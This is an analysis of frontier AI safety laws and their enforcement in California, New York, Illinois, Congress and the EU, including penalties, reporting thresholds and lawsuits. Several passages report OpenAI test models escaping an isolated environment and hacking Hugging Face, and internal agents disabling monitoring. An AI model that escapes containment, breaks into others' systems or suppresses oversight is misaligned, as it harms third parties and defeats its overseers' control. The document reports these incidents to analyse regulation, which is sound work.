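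OpenAI's argument is weaker on loss of control as a whole. Its framework states that OpenAI currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control, and does not qualify this with "where appropriate". SB 53 separately requires a large developer's transparency report to summarize the catastrophic-risk assessments made under its framework and their results. OpenAI should therefore have published summaries of any loss-of-control assessments it made for the three releases, and if it made none, it departed from its own framework. OpenAI could try to show that its other published tests covered loss of control, but that would depend on details a court has not examined.

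The dispute also shows how much turns on the counting of violations. These are the maximum penalties if a court accepted the allegation in full:

| What the court counts | Violations | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One continuing failure to follow the framework | 1 | $1 million |
| Each model released without tiers | 3 | $3 million |
| Each model, in each category with defined tiers | 9 | $9 million |

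An actual penalty would probably be much lower than any of these, because the amount depends on severity and OpenAI published a good deal about the models' dangers. Bonta does not appear to have acted publicly on either allegation.

Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Forlini that companies are free to choose their own rules and then have to follow them. This gives their lawyers a reason to keep the rules vague. A developer that promises a tier for every model can lose a lawsuit if it forgets one, so it is much safer promising tiers "where practicable". The annual review could make this worse by giving each company a regular chance to remove promises that have become inconvenient. SB 53 requires companies to publish a justification for material changes, but it does not let any official reject that justification.

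### The Hugging Face intrusion and the reporting threshold

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 and a more capable unreleased model in what it believed was an isolated environment. According to KQED, the models had instructions to hack, but not to leave the test environment or break into another company. They found a way onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI models. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to get into Hugging Face's servers. Bonta later alleged that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days.

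Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. OpenAI disclosed the incident on July 21. The delay shows a weakness in any deadline that, like California's 15 days, starts when the developer discovers the incident. A company that monitors its models badly gets more time than one that monitors them well.

In this case the deadline never began to run, because the state said the intrusion did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). California defines a critical safety incident much as New York does. Loss of control of a frontier model or theft of its weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized also counts. A model's deception of its developer counts under the same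 conditions about tests and increased risk as in New York.

OpenAI plainly lost control of its models, but there is no report that anyone died or was injured. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. It lists cyberattacks carried out without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade their developer's control, as possible causes. The July attack was the type of event that legislators had in mind, but nothing suggests that the damage came near these thresholds.

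The state's conclusion is most open to dispute on deception. OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking, not to tempt the models into deceiving OpenAI, so the exception for tests may not apply. However, escaping through a software flaw is not obviously deception, and the escape would also have to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A later disclosure, from early October, may fit the definition better. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. It is unknown whether OpenAI filed a report on this with the state, because California exempts incident reports from its public records law.

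A threshold based on actual harm is fairly easy to apply, and it spares a small state office from reading about every test that goes slightly wrong. But it excludes near misses, which officials can learn from without anyone having been hurt. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot". Under SB 53, a developer must report a model that escapes control only after the model has hurt someone, unless the escape meets the deception test. Wiener told Pho's publication, Mission Local, that Newsom had made a mistake in choosing a narrower law.

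An employee who worked on these risks could have told the state more than the company was required to. The act protects such employees when they report to the attorney general that a developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, even if no harm has occurred yet. Hugging Face could also have used the state's public reporting channel, although the office would have been free not to review its report.

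The act's yearly review of definitions may not fix the threshold. The Department of Technology must consider the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine who has to file. It is not required to consider "critical safety incident", so the legislature would have to take up that definition on its own initiative.

### Bonta's investigation and lawsuit

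Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident at the start of September 2026. He already had separate leverage over OpenAI because he had approved its 2025 restructuring under a binding agreement that included security commitments. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarizes Politico's reporting, lists consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights as the areas of law in which he said he was watching AI companies, a list that does not include AI safety filings.

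At the end of September, California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a formal demand for information that a judge can enforce. By then the inquiry had widened from one attack to cybersecurity incidents involving the company generally, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information. In his complaint, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), Bonta describes what the company provided as "just a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages.

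Public web pages are awkward evidence because a company can edit them. When Alabama demanded information from OpenAI about the same incident, it referred to the company's blog post as it stood on August 6, 2026, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. Frameworks published under SB 53 present a similar problem, because the act requires a developer to publish a materially changed framework but not to keep the old version online for comparison.

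Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, in San Francisco Superior Court. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the complaint makes two claims. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other organizations' systems without permission. The second claim is that OpenAI's testing was unsafe and amounted to a public nuisance, a harm to the community at large.

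Neither is a claim for penalties under SB 53. Press accounts of the complaint do not mention the act, so it is unclear whether Bonta cites it within the unfair-competition claim, where a breach of another statute can make a business practice "unlawful".

There are good reasons why Bonta might have preferred the older laws. The state had already accepted that the attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, which removed the simplest claim. SB 53's ban on misleading statements is narrow and has a good-faith exemption, and its penalty clause provides only for monetary penalties. In this lawsuit, Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works, including by adopting monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). He also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged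 misconduct.

The civil penalties are modest by comparison, at $2,500 against each defendant for each violation the state proves. Bonta says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. If the court counted each of 80 incidents once against both named defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the total would be $400,000, less than half the maximum for one violation of SB 53. The total would be $3.5 million if the court counted each of the 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack, and could be far larger if it counted every consumer who saw a misleading statement. The state therefore has a strong interest in how the judge defines a violation here too.

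IBTimes UK points out that the 80 incidents are OpenAI's own count of losses of control, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem every major AI laboratory has found. Pusateri added that the company had published technical and independent reports, notified affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

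Bonta told the court that the true extent of the violations was unknown because OpenAI had not been transparent, according to the Associated Press. SB 53 was supposed to keep the state better informed. Each quarter, developers must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model will circumvent oversight, but they do not have to list each time they lost control of a model. The state therefore had to ask for an account of the 80 incidents. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta's office says that OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about them. The European Union has sent questions about the same incidents under its own law.

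The lawsuit could still make SB 53 more useful, because the act leaves other legal remedies in place and the Unfair Competition Law may cover breaches for which SB 53 sets no penalty. If a small frontier developer concealed an incident, for example, the attorney general could argue that the concealment was an unlawful business practice. He could also ask a court to order the developer to publish an overdue document, as New York's attorney general could under section 63(12).

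### Newsom's order and a register of auditors

Newsom responded to the incidents with an executive order in September 2026. The order required state agencies to develop new AI safety plans and revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). It also called for research into a "kill switch" for AI agents that escape control, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Agencies could use such an order to invite developers to report near misses voluntarily, but only new legislation can widen the duty to report, because the statute defines what counts as a critical safety incident.

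In the same month, Newsom signed two bills on independent checks, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent audits that can assess whether AI systems and models comply with state law. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

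Audits could help catch developers that quietly stop following their frameworks. The Midas Project had to work from system cards, so it could show only that the tiers were missing from them. An auditor with access to OpenAI's records could find out whether the company had assigned tiers without publishing them or had never assigned them. The usefulness of audits would depend largely on how often they took place, since an auditor's report goes out of date just as the framework does.

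The register lists auditors rather than developers, and California might one day remove an auditor from it. CBS News mentions no power to do so, and the standards would be difficult to enforce without one. An auditor who approved an obviously outdated framework could stay on the register and sell the same service to the next company. A power of removal would let the state threaten that auditor's business, but it would affect developers only if they needed a registered auditor's approval, for instance because a regulator or a large customer required it.

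## Illinois's 2026 law and the daily fines proposed in Congress

Illinois will require outside audits, while California has only set up a framework for them. Governor JB Pritzker signed the state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the third state law of its kind and the first to require a yearly independent audit. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, the Daily Herald reported. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, the same day as New York's law, but two of its main duties start a year later.

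### What Illinois requires

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* borrows heavily from New York's and California's laws. It has the same thresholds for frontier models and large frontier developers, and its framework and transparency report requirements are nearly identical. As in those states, smaller frontier developers only have to publish a basic transparency report and report incidents.

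| Filing | First due | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure statement | January 1, 2027 | Yearly, or when a model changes owner or the information materially changes |
| Transparency report | From January 1, 2027 | With each new or substantially modified model |
| Summary of risks from internal use | From January 1, 2027 | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Incident report | From January 1, 2027 | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
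| Frontier AI framework | January 1, 2028 | Yearly review; 30 days to publish a material change |
| Independent audit | From January 1, 2028 | Yearly |

The independent auditor, whom the developer pays, gets unredacted documents and must describe any material departure from the duties on frameworks and transparency. Those duties include the yearly review, which California also requires but without a clear penalty for skipping it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send it to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general, who could use it as evidence against the developer.

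The act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so an auditor hired in 2028 might not report until 2029. The audit also doesn't have to cover the disclosure statement or incident reports. Each developer chooses its own auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient.

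Illinois copied New York's register, including its public list, its fine of $1,000 a day and its undefined term "large frontier model". The emergency management agency imposes the fine after notice and a hearing, and the act has no cure period. Illinois requires renewal every year instead of every two, so an outdated entry can go unconfirmed for only half as long. A developer that registered in neither state could owe $2,000 a day, or $730,000 a year.

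Only the attorney general can sue for the larger penalties, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Illinois penalizes the same conduct as New York, and also penalizes missing an audit. A developer that expects a damaging audit could choose to skip the first one and accept a fine of up to $1 million. Like the other two acts, the Illinois act doesn't define what counts as a single violation, and *Simple summary of AI safety laws* warns that courts may not accept counting each day as a separate violation under such laws.

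### Bills in Congress

Several federal bills avoid that problem by setting the fine per day, at far more than $1,000. The largest minimum fine is in the U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced on September 29, 2025. It would have the Department of Energy test models trained with more than 10^26 operations for dangers such as loss of control. According to PolicyRisk, a service that summarizes bills, developers would have to take part and, when asked, hand over their code, training data and model weights. Nobody could deploy a covered model, including by releasing it as open source, without complying.

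Under the text on congress.wiki, a violator "shall be fined not less than $1,000,000 per day of the violation". The clause doesn't provide for a warning or time to correct the violation, so the fine appears to run from the first day. It sets no maximum, and the minimum applies even to trivial breaches. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced, and LegisLetter's *S. 2938* shows no action since.

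Democratic Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner sponsor the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. The bill would create an AI safety board under the Commerce Department and require developers to share new models with the federal government before release, according to *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue* (Grube, 2026). It would reportedly set fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day, so officials could impose less for a minor lapse.

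On September 29, 2026, Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, objected. Warner promised to keep pushing for the bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). He has little time, because the bill will lapse if it hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors will have to start again.

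Another Warner bill comes closer to a register. It would require developers to register their frontier models and give the National Security Agency the weights at least 21 days before release, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*. The fine would be at least $100,000 a day for as long as the model remained available, which would push companies to withdraw the model to stop the fine. That would work badly for open-weight models, because their developers can't recall copies others have downloaded.

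In the House, Representative Nathaniel Moran's bill would give designated developers seven days to report an incident. PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act* lists penalties of up to $2 million per violation, with each further day counted as a separate offense. Moran's bill would also require updates as new information appears, whereas the state laws make corrections to incident reports optional.

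Suppose that a developer misses a deadline under each of these measures and complies 30 days later:

| Measure | What is late | Fine per day | Fine for 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois act | Disclosure statement | $1,000 | $30,000 |
| Warner's registration bill | Model registration | At least $100,000 | At least $3 million |
| Schatz–Warner bill | Sharing a new model | Up to $250,000 | Up to $7.5 million |
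| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Material for federal testing | At least $1 million | At least $30 million |
| Moran's bill | Incident report | Up to $2 million | Up to $60 million |

These totals assume a single violation. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, a developer that released a model while refusing to join the testing program would break two duties, so prosecutors might ask for $60 million.

### Arguments over large daily fines

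The case for large fines is that a company may lose weeks of sales by handing over a model for required testing. Suppose that releasing a model without waiting for the government earns an extra $300,000 a day. If the fine is $250,000 a day, the company profits from breaking the rule even if it is certain to be fined. If the fine is $1 million a day, the company loses money on average once the chance of being fined exceeds 30 percent.

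Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* argues that fines of $1 million a day would hurt even the largest companies and deter them from treating fines as a cost of doing business. This is doubtful for the very largest companies. A full year of fines would take 3.65 percent of revenue from a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, compared with 73 percent from one with $500 million. Because $1 million is a minimum, a court could fine the richer company more.

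The minimum fine is much harder to defend for paperwork errors. A developer that handed over its code and weights but forgot one requested training record would owe at least $30 million after 30 days. Officials might respond by ignoring small breaches, as the television regulator described by Ayres and Braithwaite did. Legislators could avoid this by setting only a maximum, or by keeping a small fine for registration errors and a large one for withheld safety evidence, as New York and Illinois roughly do. They could also give developers a short period to correct honest mistakes before fining them.

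Large fines could also lead developers to report too much. If a late incident report costs up to $2 million a day, a cautious lawyer will report every odd test result, and officials may miss a serious incident among hundreds of trivial ones. Underreporting seems the bigger danger for now, since the state definitions are so narrow that California did not count the Hugging Face intrusion. A clear definition and a short form would keep the extra reports manageable.

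A growing fine can also discourage a company that has missed the deadline from coming forward. Under Moran's bill, a developer that disclosed an incident after 30 days could owe $60 million. If it hid the incident for 300 days and had a 10 percent chance of being caught at the end, its expected fine would be the same. With a smaller chance of being caught, it would do better by staying silent. A discount for voluntary disclosure would remove much of the incentive to stay silent.

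The US Constitution also bans excessive fines. In 1998 the Supreme Court refused to let the federal government keep all of the $357,144 that Hosep Bajakajian had tried to take abroad without declaring it. The money was lawful and his failure to declare it had deprived the government only of information, so the Court found the forfeiture grossly disproportional to the offense. A developer fined $30 million over a missing document would cite that case. The government would answer that information about a model able to cause mass deaths is far more important than information on a customs form.

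Courts may also consider how a fine accumulates. In 2019, in a case about a motel company that lacked workers' compensation insurance, Colorado's Supreme Court ruled that corporations can invoke the ban on excessive fines. But it told officials to compare each day's fine with that day's breach instead of looking only at the total. If other courts follow that approach, a long breach won't make a reasonable daily fine unconstitutional. The Hawley–Blumenthal minimum would still be open to challenge when the error was trivial, because the fine for even one day is $1 million.

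Industry criticism has extended beyond fines. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, the trade group NetChoice objected that audits and data-sharing under a House draft could expose trade secrets.

### Federal attempts to override the states

States can't enforce their penalties if the federal government cancels the laws behind them. President Trump's order of December 11, 2025, tells federal agencies to put pressure on the states but doesn't itself cancel their laws, as Mondaq's *March 2026* (2026) explains. The Commerce Department was to identify "onerous" state AI laws, including any that compel disclosures in possible violation of the First Amendment. Laws that require safety filings could fall into that category. The department was also to make about $21 billion in remaining broadband funds conditional on states not keeping such laws.

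On January 9, 2026, the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It may argue, among other grounds, that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce or conflicts with existing federal regulations, according to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* notes that creating the task force did not override any state law. But if a judge blocked one of the frontier acts, the state could not collect the act's penalties while the order was in effect.

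The task force had filed no lawsuits by March. By October the dispute had reached the courts in a case over Colorado's AI Act, which Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* treats as the test case. The act is the only state law that Trump's order names, but it concerns discrimination by automated systems, so a ruling against it would not necessarily affect safety filings. The department does not appear to have sued over the frontier laws of California, New York or Illinois.

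Congress has much firmer authority to override state law. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would, for three years, block state laws on how companies build AI models. Trahan's office told Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that the frontier safety laws of all three states would become federal matters. General consumer protection laws would survive, which might save California's lawsuit against OpenAI, since half of it rests on the state's Unfair Competition Law.

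A federal law could override state law without weakening the penalties. The June draft included fines of up to $1 million a day and would have let federal and state attorneys general seek court orders, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA discussion draft section by section*. In July, its safety provisions moved into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026) describes a federal public registry of developers and a yearly independent audit.

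Senate negotiators discussed a different plan in September. It would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions, and would stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Trump suggested he would not sign new AI rules. In a letter that month, the advocacy group ARI (2026) and its allies asked senators to set a national minimum and let states go further.

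According to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, senators left for the election recess without advancing a comprehensive package. Obernolte had hoped for a House floor vote in December, but Congress does not appear to have passed any override of state AI laws by early that month. At the end of November, the privacy group EPIC argued that neither a president nor an agency can erase those laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

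Illinois has partly prepared for federal rules by letting its agency designate an equivalent federal standard, including one on audits, that developers may follow instead of the state requirement. Violating that standard would also violate the Illinois act, so the state could still seek the act's penalties unless Congress expressly removed them.

For now, large frontier developers have to register in New York and Illinois by January 1, 2027. A company that saw a 50 percent chance of a federal override, and expected an override to cancel its unpaid fines, would still face expected fines of $1,000 a day across the two states for not registering, which is almost certainly more than it would cost to file two short forms.

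## European Union: information requests, fines and market withdrawal

The European Union already has a single AI law for its 27 member countries, while Congress is still arguing over whether to replace the state laws. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and be built into many products, began to apply on August 2, 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, could enforce them only from a year later. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information within about three weeks of gaining that power. By early December 2026 the Commission had not fined a model developer under the act or asked one to withdraw a model.

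The act treats models separately from AI systems, the products built on them. The Commission can impose daily fines on a company over a chatbot, but not over the model behind it. Lawmakers created this difference in July 2026, when they amended the act mainly to postpone its rules for high-risk systems. The amendment was published on July 24 and took effect three days later (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026).

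### What model providers must document and report

A company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market is a provider. According to the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, a model counts as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 computing operations. Above 10^25 operations, the Commission presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, a danger large enough to affect the whole EU. That threshold, which is under review, is a tenth of the one in the American state laws. The EU rules also have no revenue test, so a laboratory that sells nothing would have duties as soon as it released a powerful model in the EU, even for free.

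Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended act. Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the systemic-risk condition, or of learning that it will. Developers plan their computing budgets in advance, so the notice can be due before training ends. A provider may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after a warning from its panel of independent scientists.

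The Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it current. It can't use removal from the list as a punishment, because removal ends the extra duties that providers of listed models have. Providers would welcome removal, unlike companies on a sales register. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

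Article 53 applies to all general-purpose models. The provider must write technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model and keep it up to date, but it hands this over only when the AI Office or a national authority asks. It must also give separate information to businesses that build the model into their own products. Open-source developers are exempt from both duties unless their model poses a systemic risk. Officials can't tell whether the technical documentation is current without seeing it, so a request for information is a routine check and doesn't necessarily mean the company is in trouble.

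Providers must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Under the European Commission's *Explanatory notice and template for the public summary of training content*, a provider that trains a model further on new data updates the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

Article 55 adds four duties for providers of systemic-risk models. They must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also protect the model and its hardware against attack, and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

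Most of the precise deadlines come from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter is the closest European equivalent to American state rules on frontier AI frameworks.

| Filing | When it is due or needs updating |
|---|---|
| Safety and security framework | Assessment every 12 months, or sooner if the developer has reason to think the framework is inadequate or that it isn't following it |
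| Model report | When the model goes on the market, and again if the reasons for accepting its risks no longer hold; every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions |
| Incident report | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Follow-up on an incident | Every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then a final report within 60 days |
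| Technical documentation | After any relevant change; the developer keeps old versions for 10 years |

The code requires more than the American laws in several areas. A developer that discovers after release that its model is more dangerous than it thought must update the model report, which California's SB 53 does not expressly require. The theft of a model's weights counts as a serious cybersecurity breach, so it can be reportable even if nobody is hurt. Developers must also file follow-up reports, which are optional in New York. However, the public sees less in Europe, because developers send the full framework and model reports to the AI Office and publish summaries only where publication helps to assess or reduce systemic risks.

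Signing the code is voluntary. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed. Meta has not, and Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the act and show in some other way that they do. The Commission has promised to trust signatories more and to send other companies more requests for information, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026).

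The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the July amendment, describes such codes as having "limited legal effect". Missing one of the code's deadlines is evidence of a breach of the act, but isn't automatically a breach. If a signatory reported a theft of model weights six weeks late, the Commission would still have to argue that the signatory had broken Article 55's rule against undue delay. That argument should be easy to make, but much harder if the report were only six days late.

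Some models are not yet covered. Providers generally have until August 2, 2027, to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance, according to Wilson Sonsini.

### From a conversation to a fine

The AI Office prefers to start by talking to providers. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical compliance dialogues, in which the office and a provider's staff discuss how the company assesses and reduces risks, as "a first tool of choice". The office held these dialogues for a year before it could compel providers to act, and it expected to hold more afterwards. A lawyer who represents providers calls the office's approach in that first year very cooperative (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

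Since August 2026 the Commission has had formal powers to use when informal talks with a provider aren't enough. The mildest is the request for information under Article 91, which lets the Commission demand the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require and anything else it needs to judge whether the provider is complying. The Commission must state the request's legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for wrong, incomplete or misleading answers.

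If the developer's answers leave questions open, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the scientific panel. It may appoint outside experts and demand access to the model's programming interface or source code. An evaluation can show that a safety report is wrong even if it was complete and on time. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois give officials no comparable right to test a model.

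Under Article 93 the Commission can ask a provider to comply with its documentation duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can ask a provider to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. If the provider offers commitments during talks, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition cases, in which companies avoid a formal finding against them by promising to change their behavior.

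Article 93's clause on complying with the act mentions Article 53 and Article 54, which requires foreign providers to appoint a representative in the EU. It leaves out Article 55, which contains the duties to assess risks and report incidents. If a developer let its risk assessment go out of date, the Commission could not use that clause to ask for a new one. It could instead request the existing assessment under Article 91, evaluate the model, or impose a fine directly.

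The power to have a model withdrawn is also limited, because the Commission "requests" withdrawal and the sanction for refusing is a fine. A provider willing to pay could in principle keep its model on sale, although few companies would want to defy the Commission so openly while seeking European customers. Withdrawal would also do little about open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

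Article 101 allows fines of up to 3 percent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently. A company with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €300 million. For a company with less than €500 million in turnover, even one with no sales, the maximum is €15 million. In New York, by comparison, the attorney general can ask for at most $1 million for a first violation.

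Christoph gives a lower maximum, 1 percent or €7.5 million, for ignoring a request for information or refusing access to a model. This appears to be a mistake, because Article 101 sets a single maximum for all of these failures, as Mondaq reports. The lower figures come from Article 99, which covers AI systems. A company that hides an outdated document from the AI Office therefore risks the same maximum fine as one that breaks the duty to keep it current.

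The Commission must take the length of a breach into account when it sets a fine, but the total can't exceed the maximum. It can get around this limit by sending a new request under Article 91 or Article 93 and fining the company if it ignores the request, which is a separate ground for a fine. This would be slower than letting a daily fine grow, because each time the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and let it respond.

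The Commission can skip enforcement steps. For example, it can fine a provider for a clear breach without first evaluating the model, which partly meets Baldwin and Black's objection that escalation is slow. The AI Office can also learn of breaches that a company doesn't admit. According to Mätzler, it has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for businesses that build on other companies' models.

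The AI Office may have trouble following up on what these channels bring in. A Commission official told Soares in July that the office had 145 staff, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. That seems sensible as long as those companies can't predict that the office will ignore everyone else.

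### The first requests, in August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler and Wright's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Mondaq gives the date as August 29. The earlier date is more likely, because Mätzler represents providers that deal with the AI Office and August 29 was a Saturday. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice president for technology, made on the last weekend of August, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

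There were two sets of requests. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), the first covered safety and security: how developers protect their models from theft by people or other AI systems, what access they give outside evaluators, whether they act on those evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. Mondaq reports that the second set, on copyright and training data, went to companies that had neither published a training-data summary nor taken part in informal dialogue with the AI Office.

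Accounts differ on how many companies received each set. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier spoke of more than 30 companies "in two main areas", as quoted in Italian in TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*, and AFP used the figure for all the requests. Mondaq and Nemko Digital apply it only to the copyright set. Their version is more specific and is consistent with Regnier's, since it also means that more than 30 companies received questions overall.

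The number of companies that received the safety questions is not public, but it was probably much smaller, since few companies build the most advanced models. Some of those few didn't receive the questions. Nemko Digital reports that Virkkunen explained that the Commission had already been in close dialogue with certain developers. Mätzler writes that providers of systemic-risk models got additional questions about Article 55, so other companies may have received both sets of questions.

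Most of the 30 companies had to explain the absence of a public document, so the figure doesn't mean that the Commission suspected 30 companies of unsafe practices. Anyone could have noticed the missing documents. In March, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, found no summaries from OpenAI, Google or xAI seven months after the duty took effect. They graded five summaries from other developers, and only Microsoft's, for its Phi model, failed. Small open-source teams had produced good ones, so cost is a poor excuse for the largest companies.

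For a year, developers were legally required to publish a summary, but the Commission could not enforce the requirement, and some of the richest developers did not comply. Older models were given extra time, which explains some of the missing summaries, but not those for models released after August 2025. If most of the 30 companies publish summaries in the coming months, that would suggest that formal letters backed by possible fines can get companies to comply when a year of informal contact has failed.

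The letters had the title "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler. In EU law this usually means that a company may choose not to answer, while a request by decision obliges it to. The July amendment makes this distinction for the AI systems that the AI Office supervises:

| | Simple request | Request by decision |
|---|---|---|
| Must the company reply? | No | Yes |
| Answers that can lead to a fine | Incorrect or misleading | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading |
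| Can the company challenge it in the EU's Court of Justice? | The AI Office need not mention such a right | Yes |
| Can the AI Office impose daily payments for silence? | No | Yes |

Article 91, which covers models, does not make this distinction. The Commission can fine a provider for failing to comply with any request made under it, and Mondaq describes these requests as legally binding. A provider that ignored the August letter because of its title would be taking a serious risk. It could argue that the Commission's wording suggested a reply was optional, and a court might reduce the fine for that reason, but replying would cost less than testing that argument in court.

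### The planned cases against OpenAI and Anthropic

In October the Commission confirmed that it had sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, the first companies it named, according to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. Both had admitted that their models attacked outside organizations during tests, in OpenAI's case Hugging Face. The Commission asked for more detail about the breaches and whether they had affected organizations in the EU, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. It also asked how the companies had since changed their risk assessments. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that each company received two requests and that the replies arrived on November 24.

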